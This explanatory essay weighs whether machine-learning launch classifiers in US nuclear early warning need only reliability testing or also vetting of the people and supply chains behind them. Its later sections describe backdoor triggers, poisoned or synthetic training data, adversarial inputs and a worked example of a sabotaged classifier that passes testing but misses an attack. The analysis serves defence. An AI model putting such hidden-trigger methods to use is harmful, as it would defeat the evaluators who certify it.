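# Whether narrow classifiers in nuclear early warning need only reliability certification

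## Early-warning classifiers and how nuclear organisations vet people and parts

Nuclear early warning means detecting a possible missile attack and working out whether it is real. It relies on satellites, radars, computers and staff who keep watch around the clock. In the United States, it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system through which a president would learn of an attack, choose a response and send orders to the forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* counts more than 200 components in NC3.

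Some of those components are programs that sort sensor signals into missile launches and everything else. Engineers have mostly written the sorting rules by hand, but they can also use machine learning, which fits a program to recorded examples until it sorts them correctly. The result is a narrow classifier, a trained model that only assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories.

Somebody has to approve a classifier before a warning crew relies on it, but people disagree about what the approval should cover. Some argue that a classifier has no goals and so cannot be disloyal, which means only its accuracy and stability need checking. Others argue that builders, suppliers and attackers can make it serve their own purposes, so a check that ignores this risk is incomplete. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which publishes more about these systems than other nuclear-armed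 states do.

### From the sensor to the commander

Infrared sensors in orbit can detect the hot plume from a ballistic missile's engines. The main American satellites that do this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of an older series, the Defense Support Program, which dated from the 1970s.

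The satellites send their readings to the ground, where software processes them in three steps. Detection picks out points that are brighter than the background. Tracking links points from successive scans into a path with a speed and a direction. Classification, the step that a learned classifier performs, sorts the track as a missile or as something else, such as sunlight on high cloud, a large fire or a gas flare.

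Once the engines cut out, the plume disappears and long-range radars become the better source. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from the Space Force's acquisition command, describes the Upgraded Early Warning Radars, which detect and track intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. It also quotes a programme manager on correlating a satellite detection with radar data. Combining data from several sensors into one track or assessment is called sensor fusion. Agreement between a satellite and a radar carries particular weight because the two rely on different physical effects, a principle called dual phenomenology.

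Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that rule-based software usually identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators validate the finding. Mission Delta 4, headquartered at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, runs the infrared satellites and two types of ground radar, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. Warning data also go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, whose officers assess whether North America is under attack. NORAD has its own tool, Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture.

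US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers early warning because it includes "informing" the decision, but it does not specify how much the human has to see. An operator who looks only at the tracks a classifier has passed is in the loop without ever seeing the tracks it rejected.

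A classifier at this stage affects which tracks a crew looks at, in what order, and perhaps whether the crew looks at them at all. It has no direct role in launching weapons or advising a president. If it wrongly rejects a real missile, that satellite's evidence may be lost before anyone can compare it with a radar's. Wrongly passing a fire or a cloud takes up a little of the crew's attention, unless every later check also fails and the error becomes a false alarm at command level.

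Launch classification is easily confused with two related tasks, target recognition and fusion. Target recognition means identifying an object already in view, for instance as a warhead or a decoy. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, sought this ability in February 2026 when it asked companies for sensors that could tell decoys from true missile threats, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. Fusion means working out whether two sensors are reporting the same object and what follows if they are. A fusion system may contain several classifiers, but it takes in far more kinds of data and produces a picture of the whole situation, so an argument about narrow classifiers does not automatically extend to it.

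### Training, scores and thresholds

To train a launch classifier, engineers start with an archive of past tracks and a label for each one, 1 for a real launch and 0 for a false track. They describe each track by measurements such as speed, shape and altitude. The model combines these measurements, using a large set of adjustable numbers (its weights), into a score *s* between 0 and 1. In a common design, training adjusts the weights to reduce the average over the archive of

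−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)],

where *y* is the label. The penalty is small when a real launch scores near 1 or a false track near 0, and it grows without limit as the model becomes confident of the wrong answer. The engineers then measure performance on tracks that they kept out of training.

If training has gone well, the score behaves like a probability, so about nine in ten tracks that score 0.9 turn out to be launches. This property, called calibration, holds only while the mix of tracks in use resembles the mix in the archive. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. A program that called every track false would therefore be right 99.9 per cent of the time but miss every launch, so accuracy is a poor measure of a warning classifier.

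Two error rates describe the classifier's reliability. The false alarm rate is the share of non-launches that it classifies as launches, and the miss rate is the share of real launches that it rejects. Both depend on the threshold, the minimum score at which the software treats a track as a launch. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

Where to put it is a question about costs. Let *A* be the cost of passing a false track and *M* the cost of missing a launch, and let *p* be the calibrated probability that a track is real. Passing the track risks a loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it risks *pM*. Passing is the better choice whenever

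*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

A hypothetical example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose the scores, on a suitably stretched scale, form two bell curves of equal width, one for false tracks and one for launches, with centres four standard deviations apart. The example keeps Reim's ratio of 1,200 false tracks to each launch.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the average false track) | False tracks passed, per real launch | Launches missed, per 1,000 | Cost ratio *M*/*A* for which this threshold is best |
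|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 1.3 | about 65,500 |
| 2 | 27 | 23 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 159 | about 22 |

The model is the same in every row. A commander who wants to miss almost no launches must accept 190 false tracks for each real one, while keeping false tracks rare means missing about one launch in six. Only separating the two curves further, through better sensors, measurements or training data, would ease this tradeoff.

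The relative harm of false alarms and missed detections also changes along the chain. For a crew sorting tracks, a false one wastes perhaps a minute, so a low threshold makes sense. A false alarm that reaches a president could start a nuclear war, so the same threshold would be reckless there. Some official therefore has to choose the threshold, and a certificate that covers only the model, without its threshold and its place in the chain, would not mean much.

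### Machine learning in warning systems in 2025 and 2026

Most of the software in service is the older kind. Mishra and Reiner note that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and hand-written rules fit that description. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still described American warning in November 2026 as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. The Federation of American Scientists reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, but it does not name a system.

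The best-documented learned classifier is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. According to the company's *Ground Systems* page, the concept draws on the archive of real and false SBIRS tracks, and a Space Force panel chose it from more than 80 entries. It is needed partly because sensors have improved. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. He also said the company would add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appeared. The model in use may therefore differ from the one certified a year earlier.

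The published performance figures are limited. Reim reported an 80 per cent cut in false tracks, while Northrop Grumman's own page gives 70 per cent. Of 1,200 false tracks per launch, those cuts would leave 240 or 360, so the crew would have much less work, but still some. Neither figure comes with a miss rate, which is a serious gap because any classifier can reject 80 per cent of false tracks if its owner sets the threshold high enough. Stengel said that the software must not missort a real missile and that it would show doubtful tracks to the operator, who would decide. If crews do look at every doubtful track, the software ranks their work and the danger of a miss is smaller. But it is hard to see how the software could show every doubtful track and still cut false tracks so much, and the public accounts don't explain how the display resolves this.

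It is also unclear whether crews use the software. C4ISRNET gave early 2025 as the delivery date, and Reim wrote that operational use would start that year, but no public confirmation has followed. Almost two years after the planned delivery date, Agahi still wrote that the benefits would come "if successful". *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) comes closest to indicating use. Its examples of custom-built AI for particular missions include systems that help missile-warning operators identify tracked threats, but Edwards does not name a product.

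Meanwhile, the Space Force is introducing a new ground system, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). It already processes SBIRS data for a centre at Buckley that handles regional military events and technical intelligence, and Space Systems Command has announced a second formal acceptance, which brought that centre new infrared processing. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which has the round-the-clock national warning mission, is due to get FORGE by early 2027, according to Sodders. FORGE's managers also plan to feed it radar data. None of this makes FORGE a machine-learning system, but its open, modular design is meant to let the Space Force add new software from industry, and a learned classifier could enter the warning chain that way.

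DIU's plans go further but are at an earlier stage. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a call for prototypes with a deadline of 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports, separates closely spaced objects, attributes events to particular actors and issues alerts with confidence scores. Military Times, in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), highlighted the requirement to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The alerts are to support workflows with an analyst in the loop, with a human only supervising, or with full automation. The call covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning, and the system it describes is much broader than a narrow classifier. Two of its conditions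 are still relevant to vetting. Companies must document their models, training data and test data so that the government can evaluate them, and the outputs must include a record of where the data came from.

The Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI in other areas is not evidence of a rush to put it into nuclear systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks two years later that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Automation also does not always outperform human operators. *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from the US military's media service, DVIDS, praises an operator who outperformed an automated missile-reporting task every time, but it gives no test conditions and proves little about the system as a whole.

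The Pentagon does not publish the thresholds, the miss rates, the make-up of the training archives or a list of the algorithms its warning crews use. Some of the rules are also classified. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* lists the manuals on nuclear weapon security and on the physical protection of nuclear command facilities by title only. Outsiders therefore cannot check what current certificates cover, though they can still reason about what a certificate should cover.

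### How the Personnel Reliability Program judges people

The rules for vetting people are public and detailed. Through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), the US Defense Department screens and continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties. The governing text is the department's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which it last amended in May 2022 and still listed as current in mid-2026. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) applies the same criteria to the Air Force and the Space Force, and adds a drug test every calendar year for certified military personnel.

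The programme sorts jobs by what their holders could do. "Access" means the opportunity to tamper with or modify a nuclear weapon, a critical component of a weapon system or the coded materials that control nuclear use. "Technical knowledge" means knowing how to tamper with or modify these deliberately in a way that normal monitoring could miss and that could have effects such as launching a weapon without authorisation or degrading it. People with both hold critical positions, as do people who can cause a launch or who handle the codes. People with access alone hold controlled positions, as do many guards. Missile crews and bomber pilots hold critical positions, and crane operators who handle weapons hold controlled ones. Clerks and cooks without access need no certification.

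The manual's example positions do not include missile-warning crews. It defines nuclear command and control narrowly, to cover the materials and channels for authenticating and sending nuclear orders and the media that hold targeting data. One entry covers people who could harm the performance of equipment that is close to a single point of failure for that system, and a commander might designate some warning staff under it. But we cannot assume that everyone who now reads a warning screen has gone through the PRP. The programme is useful here because it is the fullest public statement of what nuclear organisations look for in people they must trust.

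Some of the criteria for candidates concern competence and stability. Candidates must be dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient, able to adjust to change and to work in emergencies, socially well adjusted, emotionally stable and of sound judgement. They must also have personal integrity and allegiance to the United States, which concern honesty and loyalty. The last requirement, a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, falls somewhere between the two groups, since a reluctant officer might perform badly or might object to the task itself.

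The factors that can count against a candidate show the same mixture. Mental disorders, alcohol and drugs matter largely because they impair performance. Deliberate false statements, crimes and security violations count as evidence about character, as does misuse of computer systems, including introducing software without authorisation. Heavy debt matters because it gives a person a motive to break the law, and unexplained wealth because it may be a sign that they already have. Officials also consider conduct that would leave a person open to blackmail, because an outsider could gain a hold over even a loyal candidate.

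A certifying official decides whether someone is reliable enough for a position after a background investigation, a review of health and personnel records and an interview. Critical positions require eligibility for Top Secret clearance, and controlled positions require eligibility for Secret. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, people in designated command-and-control posts face random polygraph examinations, and supervisors keep observing everyone between checks. The official's decision rests on what the department calls "an overall common sense judgment". Losing confidence in someone's reliability is enough reason for the official to remove them, even without a measured failure.

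Vetting parts is normally simpler. An engineer writes a specification, tests the part against it and estimates its reliability, meaning the probability that it performs as specified under stated conditions. Reliability certification is approval based on measured accuracy and stability, with no inquiry into anyone's motives. The Pentagon has begun to extend this approach to software that learns, and its manuals include one from December 2024 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A notable exception is the Air Force's Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), an independent check of nuclear software that looks for sabotage.

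Despite its name, the PRP looks for trustworthiness, not just reliability in the engineer's sense. A trustworthy person is loyal and honest as well as competent. The programme looks beyond competence because a disloyal officer can pass every exercise and inspection and act only when it matters, so a good record does not rule out bad intentions. A component would be trustworthy if it served no one's hidden purposes.

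A learned classifier does not fit neatly into either treatment. It has no allegiance, debts or secrets, so most of the PRP's questions do not apply to it. But other people controlled the data and training that produced its behaviour, and an inspector cannot simply read its rules from its weights. The people who trained it have something close to the combination of access and technical knowledge that the Defense Department checks most strictly. Should approval depend only on the classifier's measured performance, as it would for a radar component, or also on the loyalty and honesty of everyone who could have shaped it?

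## The case that certifying reliability is enough

People who think measured performance is enough start from a plain fact about classifiers, which is that they do not want anything. An officer who secretly sides with an enemy has a motive for hiding it, whereas a classifier has no side to take. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Only something with goals of its own can be disloyal.
2. A narrow classifier has no goals.
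3. A narrow classifier can therefore fail only by making errors.
4. Testing measures how often it makes errors.
5. A good enough test record is therefore all the vetting that a narrow classifier needs.

No author appears to defend the whole argument. Its parts come from philosophers who write about trust, computer scientists who insist that AI is ordinary software, and analysts who want to apply reactor safety methods to nuclear command. Most of them accept some of the premises but do not draw the conclusion.

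The Personnel Reliability Program looks beyond a person's good record because the person might be putting on an act. That reason does not seem to apply to a classifier, which strengthens the case for certifying only reliability. As long as nobody changes its weights, a classifier gives the same input the same score during an inspection and during a crisis. It cannot notice that it is being tested, and nobody can bribe or frighten it.

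But the argument needs a single meaning of "error" under which a classifier can fail only by error and testing can measure error. If "error" covers every wrong classification, whatever the cause, then a classifier can fail only by error, but a test counts only the errors that its own test tracks provoke. If "error" means an accidental mistake, the kind that better sensors or more training data would reduce, then testing is a natural way to measure it. But the classifier's lack of goals then doesn't show that accidental mistakes are the only danger, because a person with goals might have arranged a wrong answer.

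### Trust and reliance

The premise that disloyalty requires goals comes from the philosophy of trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his good will. In Baier's account, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you out of ill will while not expecting them to. Reliance needs only a dependable pattern, which might come from habit or fear.

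Her other example is a shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned the food. Customers may have to keep buying there. They have stopped trusting, but they can still rely on the new security guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. A warning crew could rely on a classifier as Kant's neighbours relied on him. The shop example fits the no-intent argument less well, because somebody's ill will reached the customers through food that had no intent of its own.

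Later philosophers applied the distinction to machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's 1996 claim that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". That wording allows for artificial agents that people could trust and that could therefore betray them. A launch classifier counts as machinery because it only sorts inputs into fixed categories. Software that pursues tasks over time would need a different argument.

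The fullest version of this argument for AI is Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020). It objects to a European Commission expert group's 2019 call for "trustworthy AI", which applied the word to the technology as well as to the people behind it. Ryan breaks trust between people into five elements: I am confident that you will do something, I think you are competent to do it, I am vulnerable if you don't, you could betray me, and I believe you are acting out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. People can have confidence in narrow AI, think it competent and be vulnerable to its failures. But it cannot betray them and has no feelings or obligations to act from, so Ryan concludes that they are only relying on it and that "reliable AI" would be a better name.

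Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the fear lasts, but he is not trustworthy. A certifying official would want to know if an officer were like that, because his good conduct might end when the sanctions did. A classifier's good record has no such motive behind it, so looking for one would waste an investigator's time.

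The claim that a narrow classifier has no goals is probably the safest of the premises. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes machine learning as another way of programming a computer, and as statistics at its root. Joanna Bryson (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that "AI" often refers to artefacts that people use to detect contexts for human action, which describes a launch classifier fairly well. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a penalty, but the engineers chose that penalty and wanted it reduced, so the goal is theirs. The finished model turns measurements into a score. It does not choose among actions or track the effects of its scores.

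C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that we can trust objects as well as agents. He takes seriously the way climbers speak of trusting their ropes and earthquake survivors speak of the ground betraying them. On this view, to trust something is to be settled in not questioning whether it will do its job. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but tests it first, and so does not trust it. When a trusted object fails, we feel something like the betrayal we feel when our own memory fails, because we had made the object part of how we think and act. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, similarly describes a basic form of trust that people direct at objects and their surroundings as well as at one another.

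Nguyen explicitly declines to morally criticize objects and does not claim that ropes have intentions, so the premise that disloyalty requires goals survives. The difficulty for the no-intent argument arises after certification. Nguyen describes how nervous climbers learn to trust a rope by jumping off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them. A crew that watches a classifier sort thousands of tracks correctly is trained in much the same way. The better the test record, the sooner the operators will stop checking, and a certificate that assumed they would keep checking will then be out of date.

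In Nguyen's account, a climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares how people have used and abused it, and not much about the manufacturer's good will. This favours inspecting the object rather than its maker, although the object's history becomes part of the inspection. Nguyen also warns that people who build a complex technology into their thinking are open to tinkering they cannot see. Google could change how its search engine works without its users knowing. Retraining could likewise leave a warning crew relying on a different model from the one it learned to trust.

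### From test scores to a safety goal

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defends the premise that testing measures error. Bryson argues that trust is a relationship between peers and AI is a set of techniques for developing software, so nobody can really trust it. Nor should anybody need to, since we can know how likely a system is to perform its task. Bryson's evidence is that after every fatal crash of a driverless car, the world learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. That is good evidence that engineers can explain a failure afterwards, but weaker evidence that they can predict how often failures will happen. Early warning needs such predictions because a classifier's failure could help start a nuclear war.

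According to Lin, testing works well when engineers can compare the output with a clear ground truth. A launch classifier meets this condition better than software that tries to judge an enemy's intentions, because a missile either left the ground or did not. Lin also considers an application less risky when mistakes do little harm and people have time to review the output. In early warning, a mistake could do great harm and people have little time for review.

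Lin's account of a false alarm in November 1979 shows a gap in the argument that does not depend on sabotage. A training tape ended up running in an operational American warning computer, apparently by accident. According to Lin, an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Lin is discussing a fusion system, but a narrow classifier would have had the same problem. It would have labelled each track correctly according to the data it received, and testing it alone would have found no error, because the fault was in its connection to the rest of the system.

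One remedy is to set a standard for the whole system and derive the standards for its parts from it. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan propose this for nuclear command in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), using civil nuclear power as their model. American regulators used to tell reactor operators which safety features to install, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to quantify the risks, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to expand that work. By 1986 the commission had a benchmark that the average frequency of a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation.

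A rule of this kind specifies the result and leaves the means open. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but who may choose a rip-cord or an automatic device to open it. Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to agree first that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use, and then to turn this into a measurable objective, such as an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They prefer a number to a list of permitted technologies mainly because states will put AI into their command systems in different ways and AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. They also think that a promise to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because it gives no estimate of how likely an accident is.

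To check a system against the goal, analysts would draw event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. Saltini and Pan's example starts with an AI system that hallucinates threat data, confidently reporting a threat that isn't there. For a launch classifier, the equivalent is a false track with a score close to 1. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may check the report against the early-warning system's source data. If both safeguards fail, officers draw up strike recommendations based on the false data. The risk from this starting point is the probability that every safeguard fails.

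Saltini and Pan do not put figures on the branches. Here is how the sum would work with invented ones:

| Step | Assumed frequency | Running total, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The software reports a threat that does not exist | once in 10 years | 1 in 10 |
| Redundant systems fail to correct it | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Operators fail to catch it in the source data | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

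On these figures, hallucinated data alone would use up the entire allowance for accidental launch risk. Because that allowance covers all causes combined, the designers would have to remove the risky component or strengthen the safeguards.

Each figure in the tree has to be estimated for the case where the earlier safeguards have failed. Suppose that operators grow less suspicious once the redundant systems have let a report through, and that they miss one false report in 10 instead of one in 1,000. The total rises to 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the goal, even though the software has not changed. To meet the goal, the software would have to report a false threat no more than once in 1,000 years. The same classifier could therefore meet the reliability requirement in one warning system but not in another.

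The proposed objective also covers only false alarms. A classifier that rejected every track would satisfy it perfectly, so a reliability certificate would need a second measure that covers missed launches.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge the method's limits. Event trees handle human and organisational failures poorly, which is partly why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still requires layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. States may find that they cannot estimate the risk with any confidence, or that the lowest risk they can achieve is still too high. Proving a very low failure rate by testing alone also takes an enormous number of trials. Even so, the proposal gives those who favour reliability certification a way to specify how reliable a system must be, which they otherwise lack.

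Saltini and Pan support judging a system by its performance, but their proposal does not imply that certifying reliability is enough or that an attacker's intent is irrelevant. They list cyberattack among the main risks of putting AI into nuclear command, alongside false outputs, opacity and poor alignment with human goals, and they worry about decisions based on compromised information. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants both performance tests under realistic conditions, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on the AI and the people using it.

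### Where to spend vetting effort

The case for reliability certification is also practical. The people who vet nuclear software have limited time, and they would waste it by investigating a classifier's loyalties as if it were a person. An inspector would learn far more about the danger by measuring the classifier's miss rate.

Talking about software as if it had a character may also make it easier for its makers to avoid responsibility. Ryan argues that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to use the car's autonomy as an excuse. Bryson expects malicious actors to blame a system's autonomy in the same way for damage they should answer for. Lin similarly distinguishes people from software. In Lin's article, the Personnel Reliability Program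 applies to people, and AI is a tool that could flag items in their files for a human to review.

This is a sound argument against loyalty tests for software but a poor one for relying on test scores alone, and Ryan and Bryson don't use it that way. Ryan wants the organisations that use AI, and the individuals inside them, to be trustworthy. Bryson wants developers to record who wrote each piece of code, when and why, and which software and data libraries they used. She would also hold developers liable for damage unless they could prove they had taken proper care. Such records are of little use for estimating an error rate, but they would let an inspector trace suspicious code to its author. If vetting effort is scarce and the classifier has no loyalties to examine, it makes sense to use some of the effort saved to vet the people who built it.

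## The case that builders, suppliers and attackers must be vetted too

People who want wider vetting can accept that a launch classifier has no purposes of its own and so can't be disloyal. They don't think this settles what an inspector should look for, because someone with a motive may have arranged for the classifier to give a particular wrong answer at a particular moment. That person could do as much damage as a disloyal officer at the console without ever entering a warning centre.

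### Thompson's compiler

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he asked how far to trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horse, a harmful function hidden in software that otherwise works normally. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

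Thompson first changed the compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program. Whenever it translated that program, it added an instruction to accept either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. The login program's source would show nothing wrong, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the trick at once.

His second change dealt with that. The compiler was written in the language it translated, so engineers used the existing copy to produce each new one. Thompson added code that recognised the compiler's own source and put both changes into the new copy. He compiled this once and then deleted both changes from the source. From then on, clean source code for the compiler produced a tampered compiler, which produced a tampered login program. An inspector could read all the source code for both programs without finding either change.

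Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted software safe, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. He also remarked that people would call the compiler's mistranslation of the login program a bug if it were accidental, and that they call it a Trojan horse only because it is deliberate. The faulty instructions could be identical in both cases, and the compiler has no goals in either, so an inspector cannot use its lack of goals to distinguish sabotage from error.

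Training turns data and training code into a classifier's weights, roughly as compiling turns source code into a program. Unlike Thompson, a saboteur who tampers with those weights has no changes to erase from readable source code, because nobody ever wrote the classifier's rules down.

Taken literally, Thompson's advice not to trust code you did not wholly create yourself is too strong. It would rule out all the hand-written warning software now in service, which also passed through somebody's compiler. One reader of an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a more practical response, which is to check the suspect compiler with a second, independent one. That works because the source code determines the correct translation. The nearest equivalent for a classifier would be to have a second team retrain it with different tools, but their version would inherit anything hidden in the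 training data.

The other response is to contain the software. In 2004, an eWeek columnist took Thompson's lecture as a reason to treat important computer systems as untrustworthy and to surround them with independent technical and procedural limits. In early warning, those limits would be radars and human judgement, and if they are strong enough, the builders' honesty matters less.

### Three ways into a classifier

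The people who could turn a launch classifier to their own purposes differ in what they can reach and when.

| Who acts | When | What they need to reach | What they change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and suppliers | During design, training, delivery or an update | The training code, the weights, or the software and hardware underneath | The model |
| People who can alter training data | Before training or retraining | The archive of tracks, its labels, or the simulator that adds to it | What the model learns from |
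| People who control what the sensor sees | While the system is in use | Nothing inside the system | The input |

Builders and suppliers have the widest access. They include the engineers who train the model and the firms whose software libraries or chips it depends on. Any of them might be able to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger.

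Buyers can find it hard to detect a supplier's part in such an attack. In 2024, pagers and walkie-talkies used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the attackers had to get deep into a commercial supply chain to insert the explosives. The devices worked as pagers and radios until they exploded, so they would have passed an ordinary reliability test.

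In data poisoning, an attacker changes training examples or their labels so that the model learns what the attacker wants, without needing access to the model itself. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer* that the attacker may not need to break in, because developers often collect corrupted material themselves from public sources. That danger is greatest for models trained on the open internet. A military archive of infrared tracks is much less exposed, although labelling staff and contractors can still access it.

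The archive also contains no large-scale nuclear attack, because nobody has ever recorded one. Shaw and colleagues therefore expect AI for early warning to need synthetic data, meaning artificial examples generated by a program. The people who write that program decide what an attack looks like to the classifier, and they can influence this again each time the company adds a new foreign weapon to the training scenarios.

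The third route, adversarial input, requires no access to the system. An attacker alters an input to make an untampered model misclassify it. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of misleading road markings that send a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. In early warning, those who build and launch the missile have the most control over the scene.

These routes call for different kinds of vetting. An employer can run background checks on its engineers and ask a supplier where its components came from, but it can't vet a rival's missile designers. For them, the certifying official can only write a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, be able to access and want, and judge the classifier against it.

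The evidence used for certification may also need protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as risks both when engineers test a model and when they deploy it. If someone has corrupted the whole archive, including the tracks kept back for testing, the model will score well by giving the attacker's answers.

### Failures that somebody has chosen

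Ordinary errors and sabotage can produce the same average failure rate and very different results in a crisis. Suppose a classifier sorts 100,000 real launches during its service life. Nearly all of them are tests, space launches and short-range missiles in regional wars, but the last 100 are a surprise nuclear attack. A classifier with only ordinary errors misses one launch in 1,000, at random. A sabotaged one misses every missile with a feature that only the attacking force's missiles have, and makes no other mistakes.

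| | Honest classifier | Sabotaged classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Missed among the first 99,900 launches | about 100 | 0 |
| Missed among the 100 in the attack | 0.1 on average | 100 |
| Miss rate over the whole service life | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The unsabotaged classifier has only about a one in ten chance of missing even one of the 100 missiles in the attack. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all of them is 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Yet an official who compared the two classifiers' records the day before the attack would choose the sabotaged classifier.

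In general, let *q* be the share of launches that have the saboteur's chosen feature, *h* the miss rate on those launches and *m* the miss rate on all the others. The average miss rate is

(1 − *q*)*m* + *qh*.

If *q* is small enough, the average can be as close to *m* as the saboteur likes while *h* stays at 1. The average covers the classifier's whole time in service, but a commander in a crisis needs to know *h*.

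The example is unfair to the sabotage argument's opponents in one respect, because honest errors are not spread so evenly. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA, that most training data come from peacetime because crises and wars are rare. A classifier that nobody had sabotaged could miss a hundred missiles for the same reason if their type or path was unfamiliar, so a cluster of misses in a crisis would not prove sabotage. But engineers can look for accidental gaps by testing more kinds of launch, and those gaps don't change in response to the tests, whereas a saboteur who knows the test programme can choose a feature that it leaves out.

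How much this should worry a certifying official depends on how likely sabotage is. Suppose the official thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has sabotaged the classifier in this way. The chance that it misses the whole attack is then also about 1 in 100, and nearly all of that comes from sabotage. Making accidental misses ten times rarer would make almost no difference, but vetting the builders well enough to halve the chance of sabotage would roughly halve the chance of missing the attack. If the chance of sabotage were one in a billion, the official would do better to spend the money on wider testing. The choice between vetting and testing depends largely on this figure, which nobody has published for a real warning system.

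### Who would gain

A rival planning a first strike would gain most from a missed warning. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that American leaders would have about 30 minutes between the launch of Russian or Chinese intercontinental missiles and the first detonations, and that forces would need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order. Even if only the satellites' evidence disappeared, the attacker would benefit, because the alarm would have to wait for radar and leaders would lose some of the time in which they could launch land-based missiles or get bombers off the ground.

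But the attacker's gain is limited, because submarines at sea could still retaliate, however late the warning came. The attacker would also be staking their country on a backdoor that a later retraining might have removed, and they could not easily check it without risking discovery. Sabotage is therefore more attractive as an addition to a planned attack than as a reason to launch one.

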